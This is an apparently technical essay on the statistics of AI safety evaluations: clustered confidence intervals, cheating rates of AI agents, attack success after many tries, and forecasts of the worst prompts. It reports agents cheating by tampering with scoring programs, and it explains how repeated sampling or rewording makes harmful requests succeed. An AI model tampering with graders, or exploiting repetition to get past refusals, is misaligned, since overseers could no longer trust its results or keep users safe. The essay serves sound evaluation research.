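| Repositories × tasks | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 91% |
| 4 × 10 | 82% |
| 2 × 20 | 53% |
| 1 × 40 | 0% |

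With two repositories, half of the resamples contain the same repository twice. The interval therefore runs from one repository's average to the other's, and the true score falls inside it about half the time. With one repository, every resample is identical and the interval has no width.

The ordinary interval, which ignores clustering, still had 83% coverage with one repository. It did better because tasks from the same repository are only weakly correlated, with a ρ of about 0.04. Even a weak correlation can matter in a large cluster. Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two repositories give about as much information as 26 random ones. Concentration also introduced a bias that standard errors don't measure. Choosing repositories with equal probability gives small ones too much weight, which made the average score 3 to 4 points too low.

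Statisticians have developed corrections for small numbers of clusters, including the wild cluster bootstrap. Qiu notes that these corrections help but still rely on the clusters in the sample.

A tail metric can depend on too few clusters even when the evaluation set has many, because only the templates with responses in the tail affect it much. Suppose the fifteen worst of 300 responses all come from three of the 30 templates. The cluster bootstrap for CVaR then depends mainly on how often each resample contains those three, and about 4% of resamples contain none of them. Testers should report the number of templates in the tail as well as the number of prompts.

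### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

Qiu proposes estimating ρ from data outside the evaluation, such as earlier systems' results or a pilot study, and multiplying the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For ten templates on GSM-Symbolic, the ordinary standard error of 3.4 points becomes 3.4 × 2.77 = 9.4, close to the true 9.2. In the clustered designs, the correction raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository.

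On SWE-bench the extra data required no new model calls, and results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. On GSM-Symbolic the pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation of 100 problems, so it is worthwhile only if testers reuse the estimate. Small pilots were unreliable. With six questions instead of 15, errors in the predicted growth of the standard deviation ranged from −38% to +20%.

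The method also assumes that a new model's results cluster like those of earlier ones. Across the SWE-bench systems, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, which gives a design effect of 1.1 to 2.4 with 20 tasks per repository. The GSM-Symbolic experiment used only one model, so it provides no evidence on whether ρ is similar across models. The assumption could be a particular problem in safety testing. If a developer trains a model to resist most known templates, the remaining failures may be concentrated in a few that the training missed, which would make the old ρ too low.

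Testers also have to choose the right clusters. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, a benchmark without source labels, by treating each combination of subject and difficulty as a cluster. The formula predicted the spread fairly well (a predicted factor of 3.14 against a measured 2.87), but the extra spread arose because the mix of subjects and difficulty changed between simulated evaluations. With a fixed mix, the ordinary interval had 99% coverage. Testers should therefore fix the mix of topics and difficulty before they estimate ρ for templates.

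The repair did not work for success within 16 attempts. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The median estimate of ρ was 0.28 for this metric, compared with 0.74 for success per attempt, and it varied from 0 to 0.61 across pilots. Qiu suggests that the pilots were too small to estimate ρ for this metric, or that the simple formula leaves out parts of the sampling design that matter more here. A pilot with 24 questions raised coverage to 88% and 82%, which supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

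This failure is Qiu's most important result for safety testing, because success within 16 attempts is calculated in the same way as attack success at 16, the share of harmful requests for which an attacker succeeds at least once in 16 tries. The two estimates of ρ come from the same model's answers to the same problems, so a correlation measured for an average can be badly wrong for another metric. Qiu didn't test CVaR or rare failures, and a pilot would contain even less information about those. The advice to label intervals for repeated attempts as uncalibrated seems sensible for them too.

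Qiu also found that related prompts can make a correction look better than it is. The first analysis put different templates in the pilot and test data, but many of them came from the same original questions. When Qiu separated the data by original question, coverage for success within 16 attempts fell from 87% to 85% with 20 templates and from 80% to 76% with 10. The new pilots also contained fewer distinct questions, which may explain some of the drop. Safety testers who rewrite the same harmful requests in several styles should separate their data by request.

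### A hierarchical Bayesian model

Another option is to model the clusters explicitly. In the model that Bowyer and colleagues use, there is an overall success rate θ, and each cluster has its own rate, which comes from a Beta distribution centred on θ:

cluster's rate ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The number d controls how similar the clusters are, and the correlation within a cluster is ρ = 1/(1 + d). The model is called hierarchical because it has one level for the overall rate and another for the clusters. The tester computes an interval in three steps:

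1. Draw many pairs of θ and d from a prior. The researchers use a uniform prior for θ and an exponential one with mean 1 for d.
2. Weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of successes in every cluster.
3. Redraw the pairs in proportion to their weights and take the middle 95% of the values of θ.

A clustered standard error uses a single estimate of the variation between clusters. The hierarchical interval averages over many possible values of d, so it also includes the uncertainty about ρ.

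Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated clustered results, with up to 100 questions in a set. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave correct coverage for small sets. Only the hierarchical Bayesian model gave correct coverage at every size. The experiment is good evidence against clustered standard errors in small samples, but weaker evidence that the Bayesian interval would do well on a real benchmark, because the simulated data again came from that interval's own priors.

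The priors also imply strong clustering, with a median ρ of 0.59 and a probability of about 1 in 8,000 that ρ is below 0.1. This is reasonable for GSM-Symbolic but practically rules out the value of 0.04 for SWE-bench, so the intervals there would probably be too wide. A tester who has earlier results could use those results to set a more realistic prior for d.

As with the simpler Beta interval, the prior matters most when a test has no failures. If a model passes all 300 prompts from 30 templates, these priors give a 95% upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate. Fixing ρ at 0.3 lowers the limit to 2.3%, and assuming the prompts are independent lowers it to 1%. A test without failures provides very little evidence about whether failures would cluster, so the tester's assumption about ρ largely determines the limit. Even so, the hierarchical model is more useful here than a clustered standard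 error or a cluster bootstrap, which both give an interval from 0% to 0%.

### Cheating rates over 25 scenarios

The same issues affect safety results from December 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the security company Gray Swan's public record of its tests of AI models. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It is 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

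*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company runs each variant five times. If each scenario had only one variant, its rate would be a multiple of 20%, and the average over 25 scenarios would be a multiple of 0.8%. A rate of 1.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios probably have several variants.

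Faisal also gives one confidence interval, 1.2% to 7.8%, for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs. An interval from 140 independent runs would be about as wide. Faisal does not say whether Gray Swan calculated the interval by resampling whole scenarios or only the runs. It applies to new scenarios of the same kind if the company resampled whole scenarios, but only to these 25 scenarios if it resampled just the runs.

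Running each scenario more times can make the estimate for the existing scenarios as precise as the testers like, but it adds little information about other scenarios. If a model never cheats in any of the 25 scenarios, and they are independent draws from a larger population, the formula for a test with no failures gives a 95% upper bound of 11.3% on the share of new scenarios that trigger cheating. This bound doesn't depend on how many times the testers run each scenario. Scenarios in the same environment may also produce similar behaviour. If they always gave the same result, the test would amount to 11 trials, one per environment, and the bound would be 23.8%.

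GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is above zero, so it cheated in at least one scenario. If it was exactly one, the upper bound on the share of scenarios that trigger cheating is 17.6%. This is compatible with the published 0.8%, which is the share of runs with cheating, because a model might cheat only occasionally in the scenarios that trigger cheating. A small number of runs can also miss occasional cheating. If a model cheats in 10% of runs of a scenario, five runs will show no cheating 59% of the time.

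Large differences between models are still convincing. Faisal gives a cheating rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even if that model always cheated in some scenarios and never in the others, the standard error from the choice of 25 scenarios would be only about 10 points, far too small to explain the gap between 62.8% and 0.8%. The average difference of 0.3 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol is less convincing, because a change of 7.5 points in the cheating rate on a single scenario would erase it.

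The bound of 11.3% also depends on what counts as a new scenario. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmark, so the calculation at best describes other scenarios that the same team might write. Small changes to a scenario may also matter, since *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that simple changes to a prompt could considerably alter how older models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, behaved in similar tests. Running several variants of each scenario helps, but only new scenarios can lower the bound, and getting it below 1% would take 299 clean scenarios.

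## Many attempts per prompt: predicting success at 1,000 tries

Running each scenario more often adds little information about new scenarios, but it can help testers estimate whether repeated attempts at the same request will eventually succeed. Because responses vary, someone who gets a refusal can send the same request again and may get a harmful answer on the tenth or thousandth try. The outcome depends on chance in both which prompts are in the set and which responses the model gives to each. The randomness in responses is only noise when testers estimate a mean, but it is part of what they are measuring when they study repeated attempts.

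### 10,000 responses to each request

Angell and colleagues measured this by sending each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five models 10,000 times, with no jailbreak wording. They set the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are, to 1.0. The table compares the results with their earlier test of one greedy answer per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
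|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking also depended on the number of responses. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 responses per request, when the order reversed. Some of the increase from the first column to the second may come from the switch from greedy to random word choice, which can change the result even with a single response.

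Each request contributes one yes-or-no result to these figures, even with three million responses per model. The number of requests therefore limits how precisely the figures apply to other requests, and the ordinary interval for a failure rate uses n = 313. For Llama-3.1-8B, it runs from about 69% to 79%.

Judge errors matter more here than in a single-response test, because a single false alarm among 10,000 responses is enough to count a request as harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, 63% of requests with only harmless responses would get at least one flag. The result for Olmo-3-7B limits how much false alarms can explain. Even if all of its 17.9% were false alarms, the judge's error rate would be only about one in 50,000, and the same rate would account for at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. The rest seems to be real, unless the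 judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

### Attack success at k

Write p for the per-prompt failure probability, the chance that one response to a given prompt is a failure. If the attempts are independent, all k of them pass with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over prompts gives

attack success at k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

Two models with the same average failure rate of 1% can have very different attack success rates after k attempts per prompt. If 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, attack success is 1% for every k. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, attack success is 63% at k = 100 and nearly 100% at k = 1,000.

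Testers can measure attack success at small k directly. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), a study of teaching models values from the start of training, scores most of its attacks this way, counting an attack as successful if any of five responses is harmful. As with a mean, an interval computed by resampling prompts accounts for chance in both the choice of prompts and the model's responses. The score isn't comparable with a single-response failure rate, because a prompt that produces a harmful response 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of producing at least one in five tries.

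Testers with m responses per prompt, c of them failures, can estimate attack success at any k up to m. For each prompt, they compute the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain at least one failure:

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from m. With 2 failures in 10 responses, the estimate is 78% for k = 5. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the definition gives only 1 − 0.8^5 = 67%. This second method gives estimates that are too low on average, because the chance of at least one failure rises steeply when p is small and then levels off. Underestimating p therefore lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

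The formula can't be used when k is larger than m. To predict success at 1,000 tries from 100, testers have to assume something about how p varies between prompts.

### A Beta distribution of failure probabilities

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution. Their forecasting method is called SABER. The density of a Beta distribution is proportional to

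p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

Multiplying it by (1 − p)^k only raises the second exponent by k. The result is another Beta density without its normalising constant, so the average of (1 − p)^k is the ratio of two known constants. Written out, it is a product of k fractions:

E[(1 − p)^k] = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that a prompt passes once more after passing every time so far. The fractions rise towards 1, because the prompts that are still passing after many attempts are increasingly the ones with a low p. For large k the product is close to

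1 − attack success at k ≈ C × k^(−α)

where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) does not depend on k, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values in one of Feng and colleagues' simulations. The average failure probability is 9.1%.

| Attempts | Attack success, Beta distribution | Attack success if every prompt had p = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
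| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 100% |

The last column also gives the chance of at least one failure when each attempt uses a different random prompt instead of repeating the same one.

At large k, the share of prompts that get through k attempts without a failure depends almost entirely on the prompts with a very small p. A prompt with p = 10% is practically certain to fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of no failure is 37% at p = 0.1% and 90% at p = 0.01%. In the example, 12% of prompts have a p below 0.1%, and they make up 88% of the prompts that get through 1,000 attempts without a failure.

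The share of prompts with p below a small value x is proportional to x^α, so a low α means that many prompts have a p close to zero. Attack success then grows slowly with more attempts. Ten times as many attempts cut the share of prompts with no successful attack by a factor of 2.5 when α = 0.4, but only 1.4 when α = 0.16. Feng and colleagues describe the effect of α the other way round in one passage, but their formula and data agree with the direction given here. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one automated attack had a fitted success rate of 27% per attempt and an α of 0.16, while another had a rate of 15% and an α of 0.37. The second attack had overtaken the first by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 it succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the first.

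### SABER's forecasts from 100 attempts

The main version of SABER has three steps:

1. Make 100 attempts on every request and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most probable.
3. Multiply the share of requests that survived 100 attempts by (100/1,000)^α. The result is the forecast share that will survive 1,000.

The attack with α = 0.16 had not succeeded on about 36.6% of requests after 100 attempts. The forecast success rate at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.366 × 0.69 = 75%, and the measured rate was 75.2%.

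Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench. They combined three automated attacks, two target models and two judges into 12 set-ups, and made 10,000 attempts per request in each. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request, forecast attack success at 1,000, and repeated this five times. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors in its results table average 1.66.)

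A simple baseline, which puts each request's observed success rate into the definition of attack success, had an average error of 12.04 points. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a p of zero, so the baseline predicts that it will never succeed. A request with one success gets a p of 1%, which makes at least one success in 1,000 attempts nearly certain. The baseline's forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost exactly the result for 100. Beating this baseline by a wide margin shows that extrapolation is necessary, but it is not a demanding test of the Beta model.

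The average also includes six set-ups in which more than 97% of requests had failed by 1,000 attempts, where forecasts had little room to be wrong. SABER's error averages 0.8 points in those and 2.5 in the other six. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which understates the risk, and two were too high. The largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true value was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the tendency to forecast too low and leave its cause for future work.

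All these errors compare a forecast with the truth for the same 159 requests, so they leave out the uncertainty from which requests were sampled. A measured attack success of 75.2% on 159 requests has a standard error of 3.4 points as an estimate for the population the requests came from, about twice SABER's average forecasting error. The paper's confidence interval for its main forecast accounts for error in α but not in the share of requests that survived 100 attempts, so it is too narrow for a claim about other requests.

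When the total number of attempts is fixed, it is often better to use more requests than to make more attempts at each one. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about 1,000 requests and 10 attempts each. With real requests and about 800 attempts in total, the average error was 3.0 points for 80 requests with 10 attempts each and 3.5 points for 40 requests with 20 each. Using all 159 requests with five attempts each gave an error of 3.4 points, so making very few attempts per request also reduces accuracy.

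### Requests that never fail

Under a Beta distribution every p is above zero, so attack success always approaches 100% as k grows. A real system may block some requests every time, for instance with a filter that does not depend on the model's word choices. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests never fails:

attack success at k ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − C × k^(−α))

Ignoring requests that never fail can cause a large error. Suppose half of the requests never fail and the other half fail on 5% of attempts. Attack success is 49.7% after 100 attempts and 50% after 1,000. A Beta distribution fitted to the counts from 100 attempts has an α of about 0.41, and with that value SABER's formula forecasts about 80% success at 1,000 attempts.

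Testers could detect this particular mistake from the counts. The fitted distribution implies that about 16% of requests fail exactly once in 100 attempts, but in this example fewer than 2% do. Feng and colleagues ran checks of this kind on 12 set-ups, and the Beta distribution passed in nine, was marginal in one and failed in two. The marginal case produced the worst forecast. The forecasts for the two that failed were off by only 0.5 and 2.3 points, so a poor fit didn't always mean a poor forecast.

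However, a good fit is weak evidence about the smallest probabilities. Suppose the robust half of the requests fail once in 10,000 attempts instead of never. With 80 such requests, 100 attempts on each would produce no failures 45% of the time. Attack success at 10,000 attempts would be 82%, compared with 50% if these requests never failed. The extension cannot solve this because the data contain almost no information about π. Even after 10,000 attempts on a single request without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its p is still 0.03%. SABER's accuracy at ten times the measured number of attempts is therefore little reason to trust a forecast at ten thousand times the measured number.

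The forecast also assumes that p stays the same across attempts. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and found that rewording could change p by several orders of magnitude. Someone who rephrases a request after each refusal may get a harmful answer much sooner than someone who repeats it word for word.

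### The highest of many noisy failure rates

Testers who collect several responses per prompt often want to know which prompts are worst. Here the randomness of the responses causes the opposite error. Suppose each of 300 prompts fails exactly 1% of the time and the testers collect 10 responses to each. The chance that a given prompt fails at least twice is

1 − 0.99^10 − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9 = 0.43%

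With 300 prompts, the chance that at least one has an observed failure rate of 20% or more is 1 − 0.9957^300 = 72%, even though all the prompts have the same true failure rate.

| Responses per prompt | True rate of every prompt | Typical highest observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2% |

CVaR has the same problem. With 10 responses per prompt, the worst 5% of observed rates average about 11%. The mean over all prompts is still right because overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but the highest observed rates come mostly from unlucky prompts, so their errors don't cancel. Noise can also lower a quantile. About 90.4% of prompts show no failures, so the 0.9 quantile is typically 0% and the 0.95 quantile is 10%, when both should be 1%.

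Overestimating the worst prompt's failure rate can make a useless correction look effective. Suppose a prompt with a true failure rate of 1% shows a 20% rate in testing, so a developer changes the model and tests the prompt again with 10 new responses. Even if the change did nothing, the second test will show no failures about 90% of the time.

*Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity* (Morozov, 2023) studies the general problem for economic data, such as firm productivity estimated from a few years of accounts. The highest estimates behave like the highest true values only if the noise is small compared with the gaps between those values. When the true values have an upper limit, as probabilities do, the highest ones get closer together as the number of units grows, so the required precision rises quickly. For instance, if the tail index is −0.5 and the noise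 is normal, Morozov's condition requires the number of observations per unit to grow faster than the number of units. An evaluation with 300 prompts and 10 responses per prompt is far from meeting this condition.

When the condition holds, Morozov builds an interval from the distance between the top few estimates, using smaller subsamples to determine its width. In simulations with 200 units and 10 observations each, these intervals had good coverage for extreme quantiles, while ordinary intervals had very poor coverage. But the simulated true values had a heavy tail, which makes them easier to distinguish from noise than failure probabilities would be.

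A simpler correction is to use the first responses only to select the worst prompts, then estimate their failure rates from new responses. Rerunning the worst 20 prompts 100 times each takes 2,000 responses and removes the selection bias. This method can still miss a bad prompt, because a prompt with a true failure rate of 20% has an 11% chance of showing no failures in its first 10 responses.

Testers can also use the fitted Beta distribution to pull each observed rate towards the average. A prompt with c failures in m responses gets the estimate

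(α + c) / (α + β + m)

With α = 1 and β = 99, which give an average p of 1%, a prompt that fails twice in 10 responses gets an estimate of 3/110 = 2.7% instead of the raw 20%. This is a better guess for an individual prompt, but the adjusted rates are less spread out than the true ones, so they should not be used to estimate quantiles. In this example, the true 0.99 quantile of p is 4.5%. The raw rates give 10% and the adjusted rates give 1.8%. The 0.99 quantile of the fitted distribution is 4.5%, which is the value to report if the Beta shape is right.

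### Comparing success rates

Published success rates are often based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if both are valid measurements of quantities that are meaningful to compare. They cite a study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 responses per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the older attack had one. If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time.

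In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings that control how randomly the models choose words, and collected 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness. More random settings lowered p for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and over many attempts those small increases matter more than the decreases.

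They also repeated 160 plain requests 50 times each and got a success rate of 83% on Llama 2 7B. A published comparison had reported 88% for the best of 17 attacks on that model, also with about 50 attempts, and less than 60% for most of the others. The judges were not identical, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little. But the published baseline for plain requests, 31%, used only one response per request, which made the attacks look much more effective than they were.

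Even with equal numbers of attempts, a comparison between models can mislead if the judge's errors differ between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The choice of judge can also change the results. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, applied two judges to the same responses from three models and found that the judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories. In one of SABER's set-ups, attack success at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with another, a gap nearly six times the method's average forecasting error.

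## Forecasting the worst prompt at deployment scale

A failure becomes more likely when a request is repeated, and also when more different requests are sent. A test may have 300 prompts, while a popular model answers billions a day, and some of those are probably more dangerous than anything in the test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that even OpenAI's simulation of deployment loses resolution when events are rare enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates instead, measuring the per-prompt failure probability p for 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecasting the highest p among as many as 90,000.

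### From ten scores to a forecast

Their main technique, the Gumbel-tail method, has four steps. All logarithms in it are natural.

1. Convert each prompt's p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Sort the m scores. Give the i-th highest a survival probability of i/(m + 1), which estimates the share of all prompts that score higher.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the survival probability.
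4. For n future prompts, find the score at which S is 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The first logarithm spreads out the small probabilities, and the second makes ψ grow without bound as p approaches 1. The score ψ is −2.22 when p is 0.01%, −1.53 at 1%, 0.37 at 50% and 4.60 at 99%.

The straight line in step 3 assumes an exponential tail, which has a tail index of 0. In extreme value theory, the distribution of the highest of many draws usually approaches one of three forms, and one of these, the Gumbel, has an exponential tail. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't prove that the tail is exponential.

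Suppose testers measure p for 300 prompts, and these are the ten highest values:

1%, 0.4%, 0.25%, 0.15%, 0.1%, 0.08%, 0.06%, 0.05%, 0.04%, 0.03%

Their scores run from −1.53 down to −2.09, and the fitted line is log S = −4.13ψ − 12.04. For 30,000 prompts, log n is 10.31, so

ψ = −(10.31 − 12.04) / (−4.13) = −0.42

p = exp(−exp(0.42)) = 22%

The worst prompt in the test fails once in 100 tries, and the forecast is that the worst of 30,000 prompts will fail about one time in five. Testers can also use the line to estimate how common bad prompts are. In this example, they would estimate that one prompt in about 770,000 has a failure probability p above 50%.

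### Forecasts for 19 dangerous substances

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with ten chemical and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training generated 100,000 prompts for each substance. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic developed them from. These models date from 2024 and are several generations old.

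In most of the experiments, p was the probability that the model would answer with one particular harmful sentence. The researchers could calculate this directly from the model's word probabilities, so it had no sampling noise. But it is only a rough measure of harm, because the model can give the same information in other words.

They divided the prompts into non-overlapping sets, made a forecast from one part of each set and compared it with the highest p in the rest. The log error is the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the two values, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. For comparison, they used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

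| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log error, all settings | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Mean log error, 100 prompts to 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| Mean log error, 1,000 prompts to 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |

With 100 evaluation prompts, the Gumbel-tail method was no better than the simpler method at forecasting the worst of 10,000 prompts. The Gumbel-tail method improved much more as the evaluation set grew.

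The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Its mean log error was 1.7, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the mean absolute error was below 0.02. A thousandfold miss could therefore be the difference between one in a billion and one in a million, which matters less than the difference between 0.1% and 100%.

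The paper's introduction gives a higher success rate, 86% within a factor of ten. That figure is for misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, also links it to the tests on dangerous information. The 72% covers evaluation sets of different sizes, including those with only 100 prompts. The 86% is also based on only 76 forecasts at most, because a pool of 100,000 prompts has room for only one set of 90,000 and the tests cover 19 substances and four models. Even if those forecasts were independent, the standard error would be 4 percentage points.

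A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm by sampling 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting those that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts had a mean log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest p would stay the same as in the evaluation set. When no evaluation prompt had a p above 50% but a later one did, the forecast was above 50% three-quarters of the time. This detection rate doesn't count false alarms, so a method that always predicted more than 50% would score 100%. Noise in the per-prompt estimates inflates both the forecast and the value used to check it, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method predicts the highest true p.

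### How uncertain the slope is

Jones and colleagues publish no interval with their forecasts and leave uncertainty estimates to future work. Ordinary regression software would not give a reliable estimate. In the worked example, it would report a standard error of 1.4% for the slope because the ten points lie almost exactly on the line.

That is far too small because the sorted scores aren't independent. Each score is the next lower one plus a gap, so an unusually large gap between the fifth- and sixth-highest scores raises the top five together. The points can therefore lie close to a line with the wrong slope. Even when the tail is exactly straight, the best estimate of its slope from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of the slope.

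Extrapolation magnifies this error. On the logarithmic scale, the ten points span 2.3 units and are centred at one prompt in 66. The forecast for 30,000 prompts is 6.1 units beyond that centre. Each unit adds 1/4.13 = 0.24 to the score, so a slope error of a third, which is one standard error, moves the forecast score by 6.1 × 0.24 / 3 = 0.49. This changes the forecast from 22% to either 8% or 40%, depending on the direction of the error.

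The top prompt strongly influences the forecast. If its p were 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast would be 15%, and if its p were 3%, the forecast would be 46%.

### The future maximum is random

The line estimates the score that one prompt in n exceeds. But the highest score among n new prompts varies from one set to the next, and it is above that level in 63% of sets:

1 − (1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 0.63

Even if the line in the example were exactly right, the highest p among 30,000 new prompts would fall between 12% and 54% in 95% of deployments.

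This also affects how to interpret the share of forecasts that were too low. Jones and colleagues write that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. But a method that always found the exact one-in-n level would underestimate 63% of the time, so their rate of 34% means the line tends to be well above that level.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains much of this bias. Survival probabilities of i/(m + 1) make the top scores look less rare than they typically are on the logarithmic scale, so scores appear to rise too quickly with rarity. Fitting log S to the scores, instead of the scores to log S, exaggerates the rise further. If the tail is exactly straight and deployment is 100 times as large as the evaluation set, the average forecast equals the expected maximum over 4.6 times as many prompts as the deployment has, so a forecast for 30,000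 prompts would be about right for 138,000. Jones and colleagues had noticed that the overestimates grew as the forecasts extrapolated further.

An overestimate is the safer error, but Schwarzer and Niekum argue that it is not a reliable safety margin because its size depends on the length of the forecast and the shape of the tail. They also give the most precise unbiased forecast for a straight tail. With ten scores it is

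tenth-highest score + average excess × [log(n/m) + 2.83]

where the average excess is the mean distance of the other nine scores above the tenth. For a forecast from 44 prompts to 891, this formula has a mean squared error of 5.5, compared with 10.4 for the original method, in units of the tail's squared slope. No method can remove the 1.6 that comes from the randomness of the future maximum. In the worked example, the average excess is 0.217 and the unbiased forecast is 20%, close to the original 22%.

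### An interval for the worked example

The tenth-highest score and the average excess are also enough for a rough interval. If the tail is exactly straight, the probability that the highest new score is no more than t average excesses above the tenth-highest is the average value of

[1 + (n/m) × e^(−tV)]^(−10)

where V is the mean of nine independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For 30,000 future prompts, n/m is 100. The probability is then 2.5% at t = 3.9 and 97.5% at t = 17.3, so the 95% interval for the score runs from −2.09 + 3.9 × 0.217 to −2.09 + 17.3 × 0.217, or −1.25 to 1.66. The table converts this interval and two others to probabilities.

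| Future prompts | Forecast of the highest p | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 7% | 0.8% to 59% |
| 30,000 | 22% | 3% to 83% |
| 300,000 | 42% | 7% to 94% |

With 300 prompts, the testers can conclude that the worst of 30,000 prompts will probably be worse than any they have seen, but they cannot tell whether the model will fail on it occasionally or nearly every time.

Measuring p more accurately would not narrow these intervals, which already assume that the testers know every p exactly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its precise estimates for individual prompts could make such forecasts more precise. They would help when p is noisy, but they would not reduce the uncertainty from having only ten scores. Lowering the threshold to fit more of the scores would reduce that uncertainty, but it could include scores from outside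 the tail. To halve the error in the slope at the same threshold, the testers would need almost four times as many prompts.

### Curved tails

The intervals in the table are too narrow if the tail is not straight. A distribution can belong to the Gumbel family in theory and still have a clearly curved tail at realistic sample sizes, as the normal distribution does. Its one-in-30,000 level is 4.0 standard deviations above the mean, but a line through its levels for the highest and tenth-highest of 300 scores reaches 4.5, which about one draw in 250,000 exceeds. The forecast is too high because the normal tail is lighter than exponential, and it would be too low for a tail heavier than exponential.

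The line would also bend if p had a maximum below 100%. For example, if a filter blocked at least half of the responses to every prompt, no p could exceed 50%, but the line's forecast would still rise towards 100% as the number of prompts grew.

### Kinds of prompt that the test lacks

A more dangerous error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the evaluation set. If this kind makes up a share ε of all prompts, the chance that it is absent from m evaluation prompts but appears among n later ones is

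(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

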